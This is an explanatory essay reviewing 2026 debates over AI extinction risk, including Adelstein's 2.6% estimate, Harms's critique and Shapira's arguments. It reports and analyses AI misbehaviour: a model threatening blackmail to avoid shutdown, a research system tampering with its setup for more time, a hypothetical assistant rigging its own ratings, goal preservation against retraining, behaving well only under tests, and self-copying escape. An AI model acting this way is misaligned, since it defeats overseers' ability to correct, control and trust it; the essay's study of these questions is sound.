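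David Deutsch called ChatGPT the biggest thing that had happened technologically, but in Naval's *The Deutsch Files I* he said his view of AI was fundamentally unchanged. Hall goes further in his ToKCast notes, where he writes that AI researchers misunderstand how new explanations arise because almost none of them think the philosophy of science is relevant.

According to a chapter title, Hall and Shapira identify the crux of their disagreement about 36 minutes into the debate, but the title doesn't specify it. The next chapter is titled "Prediction vs prophecy". In May 2026, however, Shapira looked back on the debate in *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius* and said they had argued over whether AI creates new knowledge, and that Hall had flatly denied it. The two subjects are related, since Hall objects to forecasts because nobody can foresee new knowledge.

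Shapira was looking back because a recent result offered a good test. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep. The task is to find the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. Erdős thought this number was about n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a positive constant. Because C/log log n shrinks as n grows, the number would grow only slightly faster than n. The model showed that some arrangements have more pairs than Erdős thought possible, using ideas from algebraic number theory, a subject far from elementary geometry. Physics World quotes the number theorist Arul Shankar as saying the proof shows that AI models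 can have "original ingenious ideas", but reports that the former mathematician David Bessis was more cautious.

In July Anthropic's model Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when a polynomial formula has a polynomial inverse. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Fable worked alone, and the mathematician Terence Tao thought it "highly unlikely" that Fable had found its counterexample by brute force.

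These results are strong evidence against the claim that AI can't create new knowledge. Deutsch can't dismiss mathematics as calculation, because he told Hall and Naval that people create mathematical knowledge in the same way as knowledge of physics or psychology. The Erdős proof also connected two distant subjects, which looks more like one of his leaps than like the evolution of a pterodactyl's wings. Shapira publicly asked Deutsch whether the proof was new knowledge. Deutsch later commented "Amazing" on a post about it by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, and Shapira complained on air that this didn't answer the question.

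A Deutschian could still reply that the model isn't a person, because it didn't choose its problem. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch says that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". Sam Altman had proposed a test in which a future model solves quantum gravity and explains why it chose that problem and how it solved it, and Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing. Erdős chose the unit-distance problem, so the model's solution, though remarkable, doesn't meet this standard.

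But the reply gives up the part of the argument that made AI look safe. Hall's argument depends on inventiveness and the ability to question goals arriving together, so that any machine clever enough to be dangerous is also wise enough to reconsider. If a model can solve a problem that defeated mathematicians for eighty years without choosing any of its own aims, it can have the first ability without the second, at least in mathematics. According to the orthogonality thesis, this is possible in every domain. Finding a proof doesn't establish that much, because it doesn't require outwitting people who are trying to stop you. But it does remove Hall's main reason for ruling out a machine that is inventive but can't question its goals.

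### Minds that question their goals

If somebody builds a machine that Deutsch would call a person, he expects it to want to live and to look for problems it likes. He thinks it should own the computer it runs on, since otherwise it would be a slave. He also thinks that with a bit of goodwill, people can adapt property and voting rules to include it. He compares AGIs to children, who learn only through their own creativity. He argues that schools suppress that creativity when they drill children in obedience, and he would presumably object to much alignment training for the same reason.

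Shapira thinks a capable mind would protect its goals from revision. In the May 2026 broadcast, he argued that a mind that follows a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, has reason to preserve that function. Suppose the makers of a machine that wants only paperclips offer to change it so that it loves poetry instead. The machine expects to make a million paperclips if it refuses and a thousand if it accepts. It judges both futures by its current goal, so it refuses.

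Hall could fairly object that this example assumes what it is meant to prove. It describes a mind that judges everything by one fixed score, and people aren't like that. Someone brought up to avenge every insult can come to see revenge as a mistake. The two men probably argued about this, because a late chapter of their debate is titled "Clash of worldviews: goal-driven vs problem-solving".

The human case shows that some minds revise their deepest aims, but not that every capable mind must, or that the new aims will be better. To support those further claims, Deutsch relies on his belief that all evils come from a lack of knowledge, which would mean that a mind that learned enough would become good. But in the same interview he says that some people become criminals even though all of society is trying to prevent it. Those people could have criticised their goals and didn't, or did so too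 late. A superintelligence would have to correct its values before it did irreversible harm, and Deutsch gives no reason to expect that it would.

Hall's last step concerns machines that never question their goals. The debate's notes list a "powerful AI data center hypothetical" without describing it, then a chapter called "It is a dumb tool, easily thwarted", which is presumably Hall's verdict on the data centre. The verdict is a mostly fair description of today's products. Even Shapira says that when Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, starts other agents to help it, they all respond to a stop command. He expects that to change once an agent can launch something independent, like a virus.

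However, a machine can be "dumb" without being "easily thwarted". A chess program creates no explanations in Deutsch's sense, yet no human can beat it at chess. People can still pull the plug, because the program can only play chess. Safety depends on how much of the world a machine can handle that well, whether or not it deserves to be called a person.

### Wright on power and intellidynamics

Wright doesn't share Hall's confidence. In a later conversation with Shapira, he said "heaven and hell are definitely two possible outcomes" and that hell is close to guaranteed if people don't focus. He told Lawfare that one question is whether people can build a superintelligence they know will treat them well. The October interview, *Rationalism and AI Doomerism* (Wright, 2025), has a chapter called "Does intelligence want power?" and a nearly twelve-minute chapter on Yudkowsky's "key Darwinian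 metaphor".

Shapira approaches the question about power through what he calls "intellidynamics", the study of how very capable goal-seekers behave, whatever they are made of, much as the laws of aerodynamics apply to both feathers and aluminium. He told Benson-Tilsen that MIRI had run the only sustained programme of this kind, on what to expect of arbitrarily smart agents "just by virtue of being really intelligent". Its proposed laws include the stability of goals and the book's claim that power helps with almost any goal. When Wright first interviewed Shapira, in May 2024, they discussed a business assistant as an example of power-seeking. An assistant trying to raise profits can do more with a bigger budget and more accounts.

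Even if these laws hold, they describe what a system does once it pursues a goal relentlessly. They don't predict which goal it will have, or whether training produces relentless goal-seekers. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raised a related difficulty on Shapira's show in May 2026. He thinks theory is of little use for understanding systems that are only just capable of general intelligence, where things are "very messy". Shapira answered that such a system would then probably settle on the wrong goals. That doesn't follow from the mess alone. It also requires an argument that training tends to go wrong, which the evolution analogy is supposed to provide.

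### How far the evolution analogy goes

In his chapter titles for the Wright interview, Shapira presents the "maladaptive behaviors" that natural selection produced as foreshadowing misaligned AI. Artificial sweeteners are an example, like contraception in the book. People inherited a liking for sweet food, which once brought them calories, but they now buy sweeteners that provide the taste with no calories.

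The same thing could happen to an AI that answers a company's customers. Suppose its developers want it to solve problems, and they train it on 1,000 conversations, rewarding it whenever the customer leaves a good rating. It might acquire a drive to solve problems or a drive to get good ratings. In 990 conversations, both drives lead to the same answer and earn the same reward. In the other ten, a soothing lie gets a better rating than the truth, so training favours the drive to get good ratings. Later the company connects the system to its ratings software. This access doesn't help the AI solve problems, but if it has a drive to get good ratings, it can start writing its own.

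The analogy is also weakest here. A developer who reads those ten conversations can spot the lies, change the reward and train the system again, whereas natural selection has no purpose to compare its results with. Natural selection also did not fail completely, since people still have children and there are more than eight billion humans.

Dog breeding may be a closer comparison, because breeders choose which traits to reward and see the results. They have produced dogs that mostly like people, but also pugs that struggle to breathe. The comparison is limited, though, because breeders have never had to manage dogs smarter than themselves.

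Shapira responds that developers may lose the chance to make repairs. In May 2026 he complained that people who plan to stop the AI and fix it whenever they see a problem are "hand-waving" about whether they will always be able to. In the example, the developer succeeds because it can read the lies and the system can't prevent the retraining. A more capable system might behave well whenever it detects a test, or might resist correction, which leads back to the first-try problem. But we can learn almost nothing from the analogy about how often developers will fail to notice a wrong drive, and the book's near-certainty depends on that.

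Another of Shapira's chapter titles for the interview is "AI Has NEVER Been Aligned". Taken literally, this is too strong, because developers have got many weak systems to do roughly what they wanted, such as chess programs that play to win. Shapira presumably means that nobody has aligned an AI in a way that would hold if it could overpower its makers. That is true, but only because nobody has yet built an AI that powerful, so it isn't evidence that trying to align one would fail.

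### Room above human ability

Shapira also argued to Wright that there is a lot of headroom above human capability. The notes Shapira published with a transcript of the return visit in March 2026 list a framework of "Can it" and "Will it" questions, and headroom belongs under "Can it". He had explained the idea to O'Doherty by comparing birds with planes. A bird's wing is a marvel, but the atmosphere allows flight at five or ten times the speed of sound, and an engineer with a pencil can design a machine that flies that fast. Shapira expects machines to surpass the human brain in the same way.

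Deutsch thinks people are universal, meaning that they can reach and criticise any idea, so no machine could have thoughts that are forever beyond them. Even if he is right, a machine could still defeat people by reaching ideas much sooner than they do. Deutsch's better reply is that running faster or making more copies costs money. An AGI that copies itself must either share its computer with the copy or buy another one, so he expects no sudden explosion of new minds. That would slow an AI with a small budget much more than one backed by a rich company.

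Shapira has the stronger case on headroom, but it addresses only the "Can it" question. More ability makes harmful goals more dangerous without making them more likely, and Yudkowsky had pointed out this gap to him in September.

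## Whether ordinary training will be enough: the debate with Bentham's Bulldog

Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, thinks ordinary training will probably keep harmful goals out of AI systems. In an interview for Forethought, a research institute where he was a visiting scholar, he argued that handing high-stakes decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future. He also wrote an essay against Yudkowsky and Soares's book, putting the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. He doesn't consider that small, and he tells his readers they are much more likely to die that way than in a car accident.

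Shapira debated the essay with Adelstein for almost two and a half hours in Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (10 February 2026). The episode notes summarise the disagreement but don't show how either man answered the other. Harms, the MIRI researcher who had replied to Collier, gives a fuller written argument in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, which goes through the essay stage by stage. Harms talked to Adelstein while writing it.

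### The 2.6% calculation

Adelstein lists five things that could prevent a catastrophe. Each of his probabilities assumes that everything above it in the table has failed.

| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it works | Chance that it fails | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 0.9 | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 0.3 | 27% |
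| Researchers find better alignment methods in time | 70% | 0.3 | 8.1% |
| A frightening near miss makes people shut AI down | 60% | 0.4 | 3.2% |
| Superintelligence turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 0.8 | 2.6% |

The whole calculation is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026. Three weeks before the debate, Adelstein raised the last factor from 0.7 to 0.8 because he had learned that an advanced model could probably run on a PC. This increased his total from 2.3% to 2.6%.

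This figure and Shapira's 50% measure different things. Adelstein adds about 8% for the chance that people use AI to cause a comparable catastrophe, for a total of roughly 10%. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, Shapira defined doom as the permanent loss of more than 99% of the future's value by 2050. Adelstein set no deadline, and told Harms that his first stage covers any time up to the very distant future.

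Adelstein's total is also low partly because he assumes that people might never build superintelligence, or that a near miss might scare them into a ban. Harms objects that this is no argument against the book, which urges people to stop. Without those two possibilities, the other three stages give 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 7.2%, which is a better figure to compare with the book's conditional title. It is nearly three times Adelstein's headline number, but still far below the certainty that the title expresses.

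### The multiple-stage fallacy

Shapira suggests in the episode notes that the calculation commits the multiple-stage fallacy, which means splitting an event into many steps and multiplying estimates that are too low or wrongly treated as independent. Yudkowsky named the fallacy about ten years ago and described three mistakes people make: they don't change their minds enough as they pass each stage, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they give middling probabilities to everything. Harms accuses Adelstein of all three.

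Adelstein knew about the fallacy but denied committing it, since each of his figures is conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting that a story with many steps comes true only if every step happens.

His 2.6% total is sensitive to his estimates for the three middle safeguards, so its decimal place means very little. If he is ten points too optimistic about each, they fail 40%, 40% and 50% of the time, and the total more than doubles to 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 5.8%. If he is twenty points too optimistic about each, the total rises to 10.8%, and if he is ten points too pessimistic, it falls to 0.9%.

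People can easily go wrong even when they try to allow for earlier failures. Suppose there is a 25% chance that alignment is hard and a 75% chance that it is easy. If it is easy, ordinary training and better methods each fail 10% of the time. If it is hard, each fails 90% of the time. Considered alone, each therefore fails 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30% of the time overall, which is Adelstein's figure for ordinary training.

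But if ordinary training fails, the probability that alignment is hard rises from 25% to 0.225 ÷ 0.30 = 75%. Better methods would then fail 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time. Replacing Adelstein's second 0.3 with 0.7 raises his total to 6.0%.

Harms finds signs that Adelstein did make this mistake. Adelstein's reasons for expecting better methods to work include reinforcement learning and training in many different environments, but at that stage he is supposed to be imagining a world where such training has failed. Harms suggests merging the two stages into a single 91% chance that somebody solves alignment. This is a useful check because a single 91% estimate sounds much bolder than two 70% estimates.

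Some of Adelstein's other reasons do belong there, such as lie detectors for AI and research help from AIs. Harms doubts that people could check the AIs' research. He repeats Yudkowsky's point that the field has been unable for years to decide whether Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano is right about alignment, though both are honest and human.

None of this proves that 2.6% is too low, because some chains of estimates are sound. For example, the chance of drawing four aces in a row from a shuffled pack is 4/52 × 3/51 × 2/50 × 1/49, or about one in 270,000. Multiplying these fractions is correct because each one accounts for the cards already drawn.

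Splitting an event into steps can also make disaster look more likely. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. This implies a 63% chance of extinction over the century, even though the yearly estimate sounds optimistic.

Harms even multiplies probabilities this way himself. He thinks a near miss would save humanity only if the AI was scary, people noticed, they united against it, they won, and they then banned the technology more or less permanently. Using Adelstein's own words against him, he remarks that an 80% chance for each of the five steps gives about a one-in-three chance overall. But these steps are correlated too, since people would agree to a ban much more easily if an AI had terrified everyone.

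To show that Adelstein's total is badly wrong, a critic has to show that one of the figures behind it is too. The most important is the 70% chance he gives that ordinary training will be enough.

### Friendly chatbots and the goal engine

The ordinary training Adelstein has in mind is mainly reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and mark which are better. Developers train a second model to predict those judgements, then adjust the first until its answers score well. Adelstein compares this to feeding a rat when it does one thing and shocking it when it does another. The models trained this way so far are mostly friendly, and he expects later ones to be too.

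He also thinks people would have noticed a dangerous system by now. Models write out their reasoning before they answer, and he says they aren't clever enough to hide a plan for a takeover, yet nobody has seen one seriously make such a plan in that reasoning.

Harms replies that RLHF teaches a model what its raters like, which may not be what is good. If slaveholders had done the rating, he argues, the model would have learned to defend slavery. He doesn't expect today's models to think about takeover, because training doesn't reward such thoughts. He does expect them to grab small advantages, as a research system from the company Sakana did when it tampered with its own setup to get more time. When models do start thinking about takeover, he expects the thoughts to sound kind, perhaps like a plan to reach and help more people.

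A reader told Harms that Adelstein was probably using "RLHF" as shorthand for today's methods in general, and Harms accepted that, if so, much of his criticism would fail. But when Harms brought up badly behaved chatbots such as Microsoft's Sydney, Adelstein conceded, "It's not really that they were nice so much as that they weren't agentic." This concession makes the good record of early chatbots weaker evidence for RLHF.

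Shapira has a different objection. He thinks companies are building what he calls goal engines, modules that can take any goal and find actions that achieve it. He compares the module to a nuclear core and the chatbot's friendly personality to the wrapper around it. RLHF improves the wrapper, but the core would work just as well for a terrible goal. He worries that the wrapper won't hold, or that the core will get out and run somewhere else.

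This is why Adelstein's evidence doesn't reassure Shapira. *The Facade of AI Safety Will Crumble*, his essay from the same month, accuses the companies of "safety through psychoanalysis". They invent test scenarios to probe a model's personality, and he thinks they are wrong to expect the results to hold for much stronger systems.

The goal engine idea combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a model's ability can be separated from its friendliness. Researchers could test this by taking a model that anyone can download, training away its friendly manner, and measuring how well it then pursues goals it used to refuse. If it lost none of its ability, Shapira would be right about the core, but that would show only that somebody can remove the friendly wrapper on purpose. His second claim is that wrappers will fail when developers are trying to keep them on.

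To test that second claim, researchers need to watch agents that work for long periods, have real chances to gain power, and don't know that anyone is checking. Adelstein should expect the agents' behaviour to stay good or improve as they get more capable, while Shapira should expect them to cheat more and grab more resources, especially if developers train them to get results by any route that works.

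Several findings from 2026 favour Adelstein. In May Anthropic reported that its model Claude had completely stopped threatening to blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown, something it had once done in 96% of test runs. According to AI in 15 (2026), a news podcast, the company had taught the model why such behaviour is wrong as well as what to do. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes more capable models as also more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications.

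The evidence on the other side is less dramatic. Windows on Theory adds that alignment isn't improving fast enough to match the higher stakes, and that models still aren't fully robust against people trying to make them misbehave. Shapira has watched Claude Code delete things it shouldn't have and then apologise. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the researcher David Dalrymple finds current models more aligned than he expected, but the low end of his range for existential risk is still 5%. The same article quotes a warning that developers are doing alignment "on easy mode" until their models are really superhuman.

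The blackmail result is the most useful of these findings. It shows that developers can find and remove a specific bad behaviour, but it can't settle the argument, because a goal engine with a better wrapper would also score zero. The result would be stronger evidence if it held in situations the model had never met and didn't recognise as tests.

### Other people's estimates and a pause

Adelstein also argued from what other informed people believe. He cited a median P(doom) of about 5% among AI experts in 2023, and figures usually below 1% from superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting events. He admitted that this evidence is mixed, because superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress and some people he respects are far gloomier than he is. The philosopher Toby Ord puts P(doom) at about 10%, the researcher Carl Shulman at 20% and the forecaster Eli Lifland at about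 one in three.

Averaging across such people tends to raise a low estimate, as Adelstein himself noted. If he gave 80% weight to his own 2.6% and 20% weight to Shulman's 20%, he would get 0.8 × 2.6 + 0.2 × 20, or about 6.1%. Harms similarly objects that, by his own standards, Adelstein should be closer to Ord. The lower estimates are good evidence against near-certainty, but they don't support 2.6% in particular.

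The debate had a chapter on this argument, but Shapira's reply is unconfirmed. In his later interview about living with a 50% P(doom), Shapira said his guests' estimates ranged from 85% to below 1%. He considers any double-digit figure sane and 3% or less "indefensible". By that standard, Adelstein's 2.6% for misaligned AI would be indefensible, while his total of roughly 10% for all AI catastrophes would be near the bottom of the range Shapira considers sane.

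Shapira praised Adelstein's essay as high quality and wrote that they were both in the "sane zone" on some policies, including the possible need for a global pause. Adelstein thinks an AI that killed many people would probably lead to a ban, and he wants the world to do far more about the danger. But he objects to telling people that a ban is the only hope, because he thinks alignment research has a good chance of working.

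### How Shapira's case moved in 2026

Soon after the debate, Shapira softened his position somewhat. In a broadcast that Doom Debates released on 5 March, he clarified how his views on AI doom had recently changed. Roko Mijic, one of the guests Shapira had announced for the launch party, joined unexpectedly to argue that Shapira hadn't changed his views nearly enough.

In *Liron's 700% Productivity Increase, Bernie & AOC's Datacenter Ban*, a 25 March broadcast, a caller named EJJ asked Shapira why a robot sent to fetch a coffee would take over the world and ban cars when it could just cross the road. Shapira agreed that current agents achieve goals calmly, citing Claude Code, which does what he asks on his website without first trying to make all the money in the world. He conceded that developers "did better than what I was afraid of".

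Shapira now sees more of the danger in the next generation of AI. He had recently interviewed Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a new kind of system that learns mainly by pursuing rewards. In *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, Shapira introduced that interview by warning that such AI won't be as friendly as Claude seems. He told EJJ it would be more like AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, and would be strongly inclined to take shortcuts. He also fears that a single AI could escape control and start copying itself. He sees nothing that would stop this process, whereas a nuclear explosion stops when its fuel runs out. EJJ suggested that an AI improving itself might get better only at the measure it was optimizing, and so run into limits.

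Shapira deserves credit for updating, but it seems odd that his estimate was still 50% that summer, after he had watched useful agents behave better than he feared. Faster progress may have offset this, since he also said that Claude Code made him about seven times as productive, but he didn't show how the two balanced out.

On 6 June Shapira defended his position against nine challengers at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley. He had fifteen minutes for each of three claims, and audience members raised flags when they wanted a new challenger. He met little resistance to the claim that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon, partly because he was willing to count 2050 as soon.

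A challenger named Ishan raised a stronger objection to Shapira's claim that nobody will align the first superintelligences. Shapira compared a model in training to a student who gets an A by spotting the answers in a mirror. Ishan replied that a model starts out blank, with no wish to kill anyone for training to cover up. If Claude lies about its code, he said, it does so because developers accidentally rewarded it for lying. Shapira declined to discuss today's Claude and said that the world will tend towards self-copying superintelligence, as the early Earth tended towards life.

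Ishan said he saw no evidence for that, and he had a point. Shapira's answer explains why a self-copying AI would spread once it existed, but not why a well-trained AI would start copying itself. But Ishan's own example isn't very comforting, because it involves accidentally rewarding the wrong thing, which is how the book expects alignment to fail.

With the last claim, he returned to his worry about magic wands, that superintelligence leads to a lethal equilibrium even if it obeys its owners. He imagined at least five powers, possibly thousands, each afraid that a rival was about to get ahead. He expects something like a nuclear arms race in which nobody knows how many weapons the others have.

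He quickly granted two exceptions. A single aligned AI that stayed in control could keep the peace, and several extremely intelligent ones might negotiate instead of fighting. A challenger named William thought the single AI was the most likely outcome, because a superintelligence with a month's lead could stop its competitors. Shapira agreed that things would look good if an aligned AI improved itself that fast. He also said he tends to expect such fast improvement, which makes the many-sided war he described less likely.

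This argument matters for his disagreement with Adelstein because it adds a separate route to doom that a single chain of stages leaves out. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that misaligned superintelligence destroys humanity, that half of the remaining worlds contain many rival powers, and that half of those end in a fatal war. The second route adds 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 17.5%, for a total of 47.5%, close to Shapira's own estimate. If only a tenth of the remaining worlds contain rival powers, the total drops to 33.5%.

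The final challenger, Marius, told Shapira that he couldn't just assume the rivals would exist, and asked whether one dominant AI wasn't the most likely case. "I haven't thought about it," Shapira said. "I could go either way."
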